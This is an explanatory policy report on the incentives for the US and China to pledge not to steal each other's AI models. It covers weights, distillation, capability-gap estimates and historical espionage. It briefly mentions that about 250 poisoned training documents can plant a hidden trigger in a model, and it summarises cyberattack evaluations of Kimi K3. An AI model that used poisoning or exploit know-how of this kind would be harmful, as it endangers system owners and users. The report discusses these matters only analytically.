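# Why leading and trailing AI powers would, or would not, agree not to steal each other's AI

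## What would a no-theft pledge cover, and who is ahead in AI?

A no-theft pledge is a promise by two states that neither will steal, or knowingly support stealing, the other's AI models and the secrets behind them. The trailing state would give up more by signing, because it could otherwise steal models better than any it can yet build, while the leading state would find mostly models worse than its own.

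The leading power is the state whose developers have the most capable AI models, and the trailing power is the state whose developers are behind but close enough to compete. In 2026 the United States leads and China trails. The capability gap is how far the trailing power's best models are behind the leader's, and analysts usually give it in months.

### What there is to steal

The obvious target for theft is a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without paying for the research or training. The owner still has the original and may never notice the theft.

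Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. This matters for a pledge because rivals don't need to steal weights that are already public. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, defines a closed-weight model as one whose parameters are private and which outsiders can reach only through an interface the developer controls. The top American labs mostly keep their weights closed. China's models are almost all open source, according to MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

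A developer that publishes a model's weights can still keep its algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished knowledge of how to train a model well, such as methods, data recipes and experimental results. Stolen weights give a thief only one model, which becomes outdated as newer ones appear, but algorithmic secrets can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips and engineers to use them. Algorithmic secrets are also harder to protect, because they are in people's heads as well as in files.

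Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. It needs access to the other model but no copy of its weights: a company can send a rival's model a great many questions through customer accounts and train on the answers. Even using a stronger model to grade a weaker model's answers can count, in the view of the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

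A pledge between states would not automatically cover distillation. If an intelligence service breaks into a lab's network, or pays a hacking group to do it, the state is stealing or supporting theft. But if a private company distils a rival's model against the rival's terms of service, its government may have done nothing, and could keep its pledge while its companies went on copying. Much would depend on the meaning of "knowingly support", a phrase the US and China already used in their 2015 promise about hacking for trade secrets. When US agencies accused six Chinese firms of distillation in September 2026, they alleged "Chinese government awareness", according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). China called the accusation groundless. Because awareness is less than support, the drafters of a pledge would have to decide whether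 a government breaks it by knowing about distillation and doing nothing.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, list several ways in which American work feeds Chinese models: smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments (practice tasks on which a model learns by trial and error), espionage, returning staff, and the help Chinese engineers get from using American models. Only espionage clearly falls under a no-theft pledge. Smuggling chips breaks export controls, which are government limits on selling or renting goods abroad, but it doesn't involve taking anyone's model. Buying a training environment or hiring an engineer is ordinary commerce, unless the engineer brings files along.

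Because the trailing power would give up more under the pledge, the two sides would soon be bargaining over what else to include in the deal. The leader could offer a side payment, which is something of value given to a party so that it accepts an agreement it would otherwise refuse. This could take the form of benefit-sharing, meaning gains from AI that leave the balance of power roughly unchanged, or power-sharing, meaning technology, capability or control rights that shift the balance toward the trailing state. Any such deal would also face a commitment problem, which means that a bargain is hard to strike when one party will later be able, and tempted, to break its promise.

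### How large the American lead is

Gul (2026) writes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the American frontier is largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while dozens of Chinese companies produce competitive models. The company with the best Chinese model therefore changes often, and two measurements of China's best model made a few months apart may concern different companies' products.

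The longest series comes from Epoch AI, a research group that merges results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the frontier of that index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model from December 2025, scores 144.6, close to the 144.9 of OpenAI's o4-mini, which was released between seven and eight months earlier, in April 2025. The scores have error margins of about three points either way, which correspond to two and a half months at the pace of 14 points a year that scaling01 fits to OpenAI's releases.

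The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached a similar figure by its own route. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI adapted item response theory, a method from school testing, and treated models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model i has a capability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

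pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On the resulting scale, 200 extra points roughly triple a model's odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out at 1260, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. The 460 points between the first and the last mean that GPT-5.5 had more than ten times the odds on any one task. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

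Stanford University's AI Index Report put the American lead at 2.7% in March 2026. That figure compares scores on Arena, a public leaderboard where users see two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. Fortune (2026) reports a gap of 39 points between Claude Opus 4.6 and China's Dola-Seed 2.0, down from a US-China gap of more than 300 points in May 2023. The top score was 1,503, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026).

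The percentage means very little, because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would cut the lead to 1.6% without any change in the models. The 39-point gap is more informative. On rating scales of this type, a difference of 400 points stands for odds of ten to one, so a 39-point lead implies that users prefer the American model's answer about 56 times in 100, which is a real but small lead in user preference.

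The American lead looks largest in hacking. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One of the two exercises in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and requires it to turn them into working attacks. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

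The other exercise was a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and the best American models to step 28.5, though Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI call the results preliminary because the network had no active defenders and Kimi K3's overall cyber rating depends on ExploitBench alone. The testers had also switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results compare what the models are capable of, and a thief with a copy of the weights would get those same capabilities.

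### Why the readings differ

Much of the difference between estimates comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own benchmark results put V4 Pro level with American models released two months earlier, while CAISI's results put it level with models released eight months earlier. Both sets of tests include mathematics, where all the models now score near the top. On one competition set, V4 Pro got 97% and GPT-5.5 got 100%. The two sets differ on tasks that developers cannot see in advance. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks beforehand, which answers the suspicion that it picked the ones that favored American models.

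The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISI is a government body and likely has a political agenda. It also notes that an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis showed the gap holding roughly steady, while CAISI's chart showed it widening. These objections cast doubt on whether the gap is widening more than on its size, since Epoch AI's average of seven months is close to CAISI's estimate of eight.

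scaling01 ran what amounts to a controlled comparison, by measuring one model, Kimi K3, on two indexes in the same week. On the Artificial Analysis index it was about a month and a half behind the American frontier. On a preliminary score that scaling01 computed with Epoch AI's method, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, which scaling01 considers a good guide to everyday usefulness and a poor one to general capability. A single commentator's early estimate deserves some caution, but nothing except the yardstick differed between the two readings, and the answer more than tripled.

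A gap of a few months can also mean a large gap in ability. AISI found that on cyber tasks, the best open-weight models of early summer 2026, both Chinese, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months, so by this measure China was catching up. But in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. Kimi K3, which came out three months later, had not matched them.

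Estimates from interested parties mostly fall in the same range or a little above it. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). In June, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, put the overall American lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

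Estimates from the autumn disagree about whether China is catching up. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, measures the performance gap between Chinese and US models as a percentage. The gap was 9% in May and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was around 3%, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The same article, from a state-owned newspaper, quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who puts the gap at two to three months. But at the end of November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months, and blamed export controls, the state of China's chip industry and a crackdown on distillation. Bloomberg's figures and Ahmed's warning could both be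 right, because the figures measure current performance and the warning is about where things may go. Like Stanford's 2.7%, Bloomberg's percentages can't be converted into months without knowing how hard the last few points are to gain.

The 2026 evidence best supports a lead of four to eight months in broad capability. The lead is smaller in everyday use and was considerably larger in offensive hacking, at least in July.

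The value of a stolen model depends on how long the trailing power would need to reach the same level unaided, which scaling01 calls the forward-looking gap. The month figures so far are backward-looking and measure how long ago the leader was where the trailing power is now. By extending trend lines, scaling01 estimates that Chinese models will match Mythos Preview about 11 months after its announcement, or nearer nine if the fastest-improving Chinese labs keep up their pace. The trends may not continue, but this forecast is about twice the backward-looking figure for Kimi K3.

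Public comparisons also leave out the models that labs keep to themselves. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it and declined to release it to the public. A thief inside the lab could have taken it in February. Every measured gap also already includes whatever Chinese developers have gained by copying. tilmanr and Schaeffer separate copied capability from what developers achieved on their own, to ask the related question of what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down. If both sides kept a pledge, the gap would presumably grow, but we can't tell from benchmarks by how much.

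### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time. After the Beijing summit in May, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The protocol is the closest the announced agenda has come to addressing theft, but it concerns criminals and terrorists and does not cover what the two governments might steal from each other.

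On 20 September, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and announced that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents that could threaten national security, Lim and Kok reported. Trump and Xi agreed on the alert system at the White House days later. Trump said he was reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Afterwards he announced an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve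 humans, Bessent says* (2026). A fourth meeting is due in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

The reported results of the three meetings include no promise about stealing models. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Lim and Kok that distillation could come up in later rounds, once there is more trust.

The items that did get through don't reduce either side's capabilities. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said the proposed alert channel, for example, requires the two countries only to acknowledge shared vulnerabilities. An effective no-theft pledge, however, could restrict China's ability to catch up, and Beijing has objected to measures that could do that.

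At least one analyst, Paul Triolo, who follows the industry, has nevertheless proposed putting theft on the agenda. He suggested that the dialogue could become a "crisis management mechanism" in which the two governments define red lines around several dangers, including model theft, AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity and autonomous military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander reply that this is more than anyone can reasonably hope for in the next phase. They want technical experts to meet regularly and share what they know about testing and reducing risks, with neither side making concessions in return for the other's action. Red lines might follow, but only after a gradual process has restored some trust.

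MacCarthy and Schonander's model is the 2024 statement in which Xi and President Biden both affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government thought the restraint wise for its own reasons, so neither needed a concession from the other. That approach works for nuclear launch decisions and probably for incident alerts. It suits a no-theft pledge poorly, because a trailing power has no comparable reason of its own to stop stealing. MacCarthy and Schonander would also keep chip export controls and Chinese access to American models out of the dialogue, and concessions on these are among those China would be most likely to seek in exchange for a pledge. If they are right about what the dialogue can handle, a no-theft pledge would need a separate negotiation in which the two sides trade concessions.

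## How much does a trailing state gain from theft?

How much China would want in return for a pledge not to steal AI depends on how much it gains from theft. Nobody has measured that gain for AI, partly because a state that steals a model has reason to keep the theft secret. The best measurement for any technology comes from East Germany, whose foreign intelligence service kept detailed records that survived the fall of the Berlin Wall.

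### East German industrial espionage

The Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, logged the scientific and technical items that its informants in the West delivered, with the date, the source and a few keywords for each. The log has 189,725 entries. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) used it to estimate how much stolen technology helped East German industry keep up with West German industry between 1970 and 1989.

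Glitz and Meyersson (2017), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, the working-paper version of the same study, explain how they turned this log into economic data. They took the 2,000 most common keywords and assigned as many as they could to 16 industrial sectors. That placed about 152,000 entries in at least one sector, and two-thirds of those concerned computers and electronics. For each sector they also calculated total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from given amounts of labour and capital. They defined the gap as the logarithm of West German productivity divided by East German productivity. In simplified form, their main equation is

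change in gap = ρ × (stolen items ÷ output) + η × (patent gap) − θ × (initial gap) + sector and year effects + error

The change is measured over three years, and the stolen items are those that arrived in the three years before that, per million euros of East German output. Patents are a proxy for each country's own research. The sector effects remove lasting differences between industries, and the year effects remove shocks that hit all industries at once. If espionage works, ρ is negative, because more stolen information shrinks the gap.

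In the published version of the study, one standard deviation more information from espionage cut the productivity gap between East and West Germany by 7.3 percentage points, according to ITIF (2022), a Washington technology policy think tank. Without espionage, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. The working paper put that ratio at about 35% in 1989, so it would have been about 30% without espionage. Espionage therefore helped East Germany, but the country remained far behind.

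The size of the total gain is less certain than its direction. In the working paper, one standard deviation of information was worth 6.9 points, close to the published figure, but the ratio would have been only about 6% lower without espionage. The published estimate of the total effect of two decades of spying is more than twice as large.

The Stasi may have spied most in industries that were going to catch up or fall behind anyway. To address this, Glitz and Meyersson used instrumental variables, which affect how much information was stolen but affect productivity in no other way. The first was the flow of information from informants already active in 1970, divided among sectors as it had been that year, so that later changes in the Stasi's priorities could not affect the division. The second was the loss of productive informants who stopped delivering, in many cases probably because they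 had retired or changed jobs. The ordinary estimate of ρ in the working paper was −0.049. The first instrument gave −0.066 and the second gave −0.121, though the differences could be due to chance. Glitz and Meyersson also checked 18 other developed countries, which received none of the Stasi's material. None of them showed a statistically significant gain on West Germany in the sectors where the Stasi was most active.

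### Where stolen knowledge helped most

The returns were much larger in sectors where East Germany was already close to West Germany. In the working paper, Glitz and Meyersson sorted their observations into four groups by the size of the initial gap. One more stolen item per million euros of output changed the gap by −0.388 in the group with the smallest gaps. The effect shrank to −0.128, −0.065 and −0.032 as the gaps grew, and the last of these is not distinguishable from zero. By these estimates, the same amount of information was worth about twelve times as much in the group with the smallest gaps as in the group with the largest. Glitz and Meyersson attribute this to absorptive capacity, meaning that engineers who are far behind often can't use a stolen document that would help engineers who already nearly know how to do the work.

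Theft did not close the large gap between East and West Germany in computers and electronics. East Germany's leaders had decided to become a world power in computing, and they directed most of their technical espionage at the sector. In 1989, West German productivity in the sector was still more than five times East Germany's, a wider gap than in 1972. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without espionage it would have been nearly seven times as high. This may overstate the benefit of espionage, because their simulation gives an item the same average effect in every sector, and this was one of the sectors where items probably had less effect.

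Most of the items seem to have been useless. Stasi evaluators graded a large share of them and rated only 2.8% of those "very valuable". These few had by far the largest effect on productivity. The many items with middling grades had no measurable effect, although those with a low grade seem to have helped a little.

Espionage also displaced East Germany's own research. One more stolen item per million euros of output went with 0.115 fewer East German patent applications over the next three years, more than a third of the average rate. West German patenting did not change. Patents are an imperfect measure here, since a firm that has copied something has good reasons not to patent it. In the working paper's simulation, East Germany without espionage would have made up about a quarter of the lost productivity by doing more research of its own. A state that pledges to stop stealing therefore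 gives up less than the full value of what it would have stolen, because it would work out some of it for itself.

A trailing state would save very little money by giving up theft. The last head of East Germany's foreign intelligence service put its yearly operating budget at the end of the 1980s at about 17.5 million East German marks plus 13.5 million West German marks. Glitz and Meyersson's results imply that the spying brought benefits worth about 7.3 billion West German marks in 1988. They warn that the cost figures are unreliable, but the error would have to be enormous for the spying to have been a bad investment.

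Evidence on China is thinner. Kao and Tadepalli (2026), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, collected 164 publicly known cases of espionage against American firms, 80% of which benefited China. They found heavy losses for the victims but no evidence that China's exports gained world market share in the affected sectors. This is weak evidence against a gain, as they acknowledge. Chinese exports were also growing in sectors where the spies had failed, so it is hard to say how fast exports would have grown without the theft. Export figures would also miss any military gain, or any gain Chinese firms made in their home market.

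### The Soviet atomic bomb

The East German study measures a steady flow of ordinary industrial knowledge. Stealing a single strategic technology may work differently, and the best-known example is the Soviet atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and several other spies gave the Soviet Union details of the American plutonium bomb, and the Soviets tested a close copy in August 1949.

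How much time stolen intelligence saved the Soviet atomic bomb project is still in dispute. In 1951 the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the intelligence, a saving of two or three years.

Estimates of how much time theft saved the Soviet bomb project differ because they depend on what was delaying the project. Making plutonium for a bomb required a reactor, and a reactor required a great deal of uranium, which the Soviet Union was badly short of in 1945. Its first production reactor did not start up until 1948. If the physicists were mostly waiting for plutonium, they could have finished their own design in the meantime, and the stolen one saved little time. The intelligence saved a good deal more if it also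 kept them from building the wrong plant. Any estimate must also account for public information, since Soviet scientists closely read the Smyth Report, a long technical history of the US project that the US government published in August 1945. Most of the surviving witnesses also had a stake in the answer. In the 1990s, retired intelligence officers claimed much of the credit for the bomb, and the physicists objected.

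Soviet physicists had their own design, which was lighter than the American bomb and about twice as powerful, and they tested it in 1951. They built a copy of the American bomb first because the Americans had already shown that it worked. So the spies supplied some certainty along with the design, and that is valuable to a state in a hurry even when its own scientists are close to building a bomb themselves.

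### What a thief of AI would save

*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) explained that stealing a model's weights gives the thief its capabilities without assembling an elite team, spending months on research or paying for training, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The thief can also modify the model and build on it. Toner runs the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board.

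The price of the final training run understates what a developer spends, because many experiments fail before one succeeds. DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training a model, for example, left out its earlier research and test runs, as the company said at the time. A thief who steals the weights gets the result of all that work but doesn't learn which ideas failed, which stolen algorithmic secrets can reveal. Toner notes that such a secret may fit in a few sentences, or even one. This is consistent with the East German finding that a handful of items produced most of the benefit, and it means the number of thefts is a poor measure of their value.

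A state that can afford to develop its own models probably gains more from the time that theft saves than from the money. If Chinese models take 11 months to match Mythos Preview, as scaling01 forecasts, a copy stolen when Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 would have given China capabilities that it would otherwise lack until about March 2027.

Those months matter most where a better model gives an immediate advantage over an opponent, most clearly in hacking. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026), also of the Georgetown centre, told a US congressional commission that China had limited reasons to steal AI until recently, but that these are growing because leading models now give a tactical advantage in cybersecurity. Lohn adds that China cannot try out a model its developer has not released, so it would have to steal Mythos even to learn what it can do.

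### What limits the gain

A state that steals a model still needs chips to run it, much as the Soviet atomic bomb project needed uranium however much information it had. A modest number of chips would be enough to run copies for an intelligence service. Offering the model to hundreds of millions of people, or running very large numbers of copies to speed up research, would take far more, and export controls make those chips scarce in China. The value of stolen weights therefore depends on how many chips the thief can spare, and on what it could do by running its own models on them instead.

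Chip designs are an even clearer case. In January 2026 an American court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets, many of them about Google's AI chips. Toner points out that chip designs are of limited use to anyone who can't also have the chips made in a leading-edge factory, and nearly all of those factories belong to TSMC, a Taiwanese company.

Running a model also takes less skill than improving it. Lohn argues that China has gained from stealing blueprints, but that the knowledge needed to turn them into working systems is more useful. He gives the example of the lithography machine that prints the most advanced chips. A thief would struggle to build one even with the full drawings, and keeping it running takes decades of experience that engineers haven't written down. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of training frontier models. But Lohn expects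 this protection to weaken, because companies that reorganise their work around AI agents are writing down much of what only their staff used to know, and a thief can copy those records.

A stolen model also loses value over time. The leader soon builds a better one, so the thief matches the leader's best model for perhaps a few months. The thief's own developers also improve, and once they can build a model as good as the stolen one, it is no longer worth much. The theft might still bring a lasting benefit if the thief used the stolen model to speed up its own research in the meantime, for example by having it write code or training data. No one knows how large that benefit would be, but it is the part of the gain most likely to grow as models do more of the work of AI research.

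A trailing state might also distrust a model it stole. According to Lohn, China blocks American AI services, has steered its companies away from buying American chips even when the US allows the sales, and may fear technology that its owner could cut off or tamper with. Experiments have shown that planting as few as 250 documents in the training data can give a model a hidden trigger. A government worried about this would hesitate to put a stolen American model in charge of anything important. Chinese companies also compete by giving their models away, but a stolen model would be hard to publish because it would be evidence of the theft.

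Lohn concludes that China's incentives to steal are "mixed". That seems right for commercial use, but it applies less to using a stolen model for hacking. An intelligence service could run the model in secret on a limited number of chips, and nobody's economy would depend on it.

### Distillation and the accusations of 2026

Distillation offers some of the same savings. Toner told the Senate that it cannot capture a whole model. It can, though, shorten or skip stages of a developer's own training, chiefly by supplying good training data. It also works only on models that outsiders can query. If a lab keeps its best model for its own staff, as Anthropic at first did with Mythos Preview, a distiller cannot collect its outputs to train on, but someone who copied the weights could have the model. The more capability labs keep internal, the more the trailing power would give up by promising not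 to steal weights, because it could not get that capability through distillation instead.

For now, Washington complains most about distillation. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused Chinese companies of distillation campaigns that let them release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 22 July he accused Moonshot AI of developing Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's model Fable, and the US Treasury threatened sanctions within hours.

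On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory on what the NSA called "Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns" against American developers. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. They also disputed DeepSeek's $5.6 million cost figure, saying it omits the cost of the data the company obtained by distillation.

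China denied all of the US claims. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance, according to Associated Press' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with corporate customers, told reporters that Kimi K3's performance came from original changes to its architecture, as 李 (2026) reported in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* the day before the White House accusation. The company says these changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as its predecessor. 科技日报's *正听* (2026), a commentary in China's official science newspaper, emphasizes the technical report in which Moonshot described them. Moonshot's point is reasonable about the architecture itself, because a model's answers reveal little about how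 its developer built it, so distillation is a poor way to obtain a new architecture.

The release dates also cast doubt on the accusation. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied to Kratsios that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a Guinness record, according to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. Decode39's *Preparing for Xi while fighting over AI* adds that Moonshot was reportedly testing K3 internally months before Fable had been available for long enough to explain K3's performance. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers outside China also pointed to the lack of public evidence. The most telling doubt came from Dean Ball of OpenAI, who said that distillation could not account for how good K3 was, even though he attacked it for undercutting the companies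 that pay for frontier research.

Still, the dates count against only the narrow charge about Fable. In September the agencies made a broader charge, that Moonshot had collected millions of exchanges with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models since mid-2025, which would have left plenty of time to use them in K3. A company can also invent a better architecture and then train it partly on a rival's answers.

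It is unclear how much distillation contributes. The agencies call it the core of the Chinese companies' method, while Toner thought in April that it was unlikely to be even the main reason Chinese developers keep up. No public measurement backs either view. The only solid evidence is the number of exchanges, which shows how hard the companies tried but not how much they gained. Anthropic, for instance, counted more than 16 million exchanges by three Chinese firms. The agencies may have unpublished evidence. On the public evidence, distillation gave Chinese developers real help, but Kimi K3 would probably have been a strong model without it. A pledge that covered only espionage would still let them benefit from distillation.

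### Does the gain grow with the gap?

A trailing state seems to gain the most from theft when it is moderately far behind. In the East German results, stolen knowledge did almost nothing where the gap was large, and a state with no gap to close has little to gain from copying its rival's model.

A simple formula shows how that could happen. Let g be the gap in months, and suppose that what there is to take grows in proportion to it, while the share that the thief can use shrinks as the gap widens:

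gain = g × e^(−g/k)

Here k measures how well the thief can use technology more advanced than its own. The gain is zero when the gap, g, is zero and highest when g equals k. If k is 12 months, the gain is 3.6 months for a gap of six months, 4.4 months for a gap of 12 months, and only 1.8 months for a gap of 36 months. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has estimated k for AI.

It would also differ depending on what a state steals. Using another developer's algorithmic secrets takes people who could almost have found them, so k should be fairly small. Running a finished model takes much less understanding, and a state two or three years behind could do it if it had the chips. For weights, the peak should therefore lie at a much larger gap, and chips may matter more than skill.

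The East German study is good evidence that returns from theft fall when the thief is far behind, although it covers a single planned economy and technologies that took years to put into production. It does not support the idea that returns also fall when the gap is small. Returns were highest in the group with the smallest gaps, which probably included industries such as food and energy, where East Germany's measured productivity at times matched or exceeded West Germany's. Returns may have been high in this group because an industry uses thousands of techniques, and a country that is level on average can still lack many of them.

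When the trailing state's models are almost as good as the leader's, it clearly gains little from stealing model weights, because a copy of a model no better than its own is worth little. It is doubtful that the gain from stealing algorithmic secrets also falls, because two labs with equally good models may have used different methods, and each could learn from the other's.

China is four to eight months behind and has engineers who can build models like Kimi K3, so it is close enough to use most of what it might steal. If the gap shrank to a month or two, stolen weights would be worth much less to China, unless American labs were keeping far better models to themselves. Stolen algorithmic secrets might be worth just as much as before.

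## What would the leader gain from a pledge, and what would it give up?

If China kept a pledge, the United States could gain a longer lead, lower spending on security, and time for safety work. In return it would have to stop some spying that it now considers legitimate.

### A longer lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues for protecting the American lead by describing two futures. In one, the United States closes the gaps in its export controls and curbs distillation, and by 2028 its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, the United States does neither, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

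Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It says Chinese labs stay close anyway because of their talent and two workarounds: they get American chips through smugglers or foreign data centres, and they distil American models. If both workarounds ended, the American lead should grow.

Anthropic would profit from the policies it recommends. It sells access to closed models, competes with cheaper Chinese ones, and says Chinese firms have distilled its own. Its argument could still be right, but the figure of 12 to 24 months is its own forecast, and Anthropic doesn't separate the effect of distillation from that of chips. Its argument also doesn't depend on stolen weights.

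Simulation games also give some reason to worry about stolen weights. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise, players act as the American and Chinese governments and as AI companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. The people who ran 43 of these games over four years found that stealing weights or research secrets was among the most common moves. Players don't face prison or sanctions, so the games may exaggerate how often real governments would try it. The games are better evidence about incentives, since people playing these roles often decided theft was worth a move.

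Theft can also cost the victims a lot of money. Kao and Tadepalli found that revenue and research spending at American firms fell by roughly 40% within five years of a theft. Firms that spies had targeted without success had no such decline, which suggests that theft caused it, although badly run firms may be both easier to rob and more likely to shrink. American exports in the affected sectors fell by 60% over a decade. Theft alone seems unlikely to explain such a large drop, because the spies had robbed only some of the firms in each sector.

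A frontier AI lab might lose less than these firms did. An intelligence service that steals a model to use for hacking takes no customers from the developer, and a company that openly sold a stolen model would reveal the theft. Distillation is a bigger commercial threat because the company that does it can sell the resulting model.

### Security and time for safety

A pledge would probably save little on security at first. Labs would still have to guard their models against criminals, other states and their own staff, and they could hardly relax because of a promise they couldn't check. American defences also need to improve. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

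If trust grew, the leader could save money and speed up its research by relaxing the precautions that only a major intelligence service makes necessary. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that AI companies monitor their software more closely, watch their premises and silo information, so that each employee sees only what they need. Siloing slows research because researchers can't see each other's results. IFP also expects weights and research advances to become more valuable to thieves as AI systems take over AI research, so such precautions will probably become more necessary.

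Time could be worth more to the leader than money or convenience. Suppose American models are eight months ahead, but Chinese intelligence obtains a copy of each new model three months after its completion. If the developer then spends four months fixing a safety problem before starting the next one, the United States loses its lead before the work ends. If both sides keep a pledge, the developer can spend the same four months and still be four months ahead.

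Anthropic argues that companies in a close race feel pressure to release models without proper testing and that governments become reluctant to regulate them. IFP also wants a longer American lead to give the government more time to manage the risks of automated AI research.

But American developers are also racing one another. A pledge by China would give Anthropic, OpenAI and Google no reason to wait for each other, so they might spend the extra months building stronger models. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July asking Washington to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development, which suggests that many of them don't expect their employers to slow down on their own. A longer lead makes caution less risky for the companies, but they would probably use the time for safety work only if a law or an agreement among them required it.

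### The American rule on economic spying

The United States already says it keeps to a limited rule against theft. In 2013 James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, said that American agencies do not steal foreign companies' trade secrets on behalf of US companies, or give US companies the intelligence they collect, to make those companies more competitive or profitable. President Biden's *Executive Order 14086* (2022) contains a similar rule for signals intelligence, which includes intercepting messages and hacking. It prohibits agencies from collecting trade secrets to give American companies or industries a commercial advantage, but allows them to collect trade secrets to protect national security.

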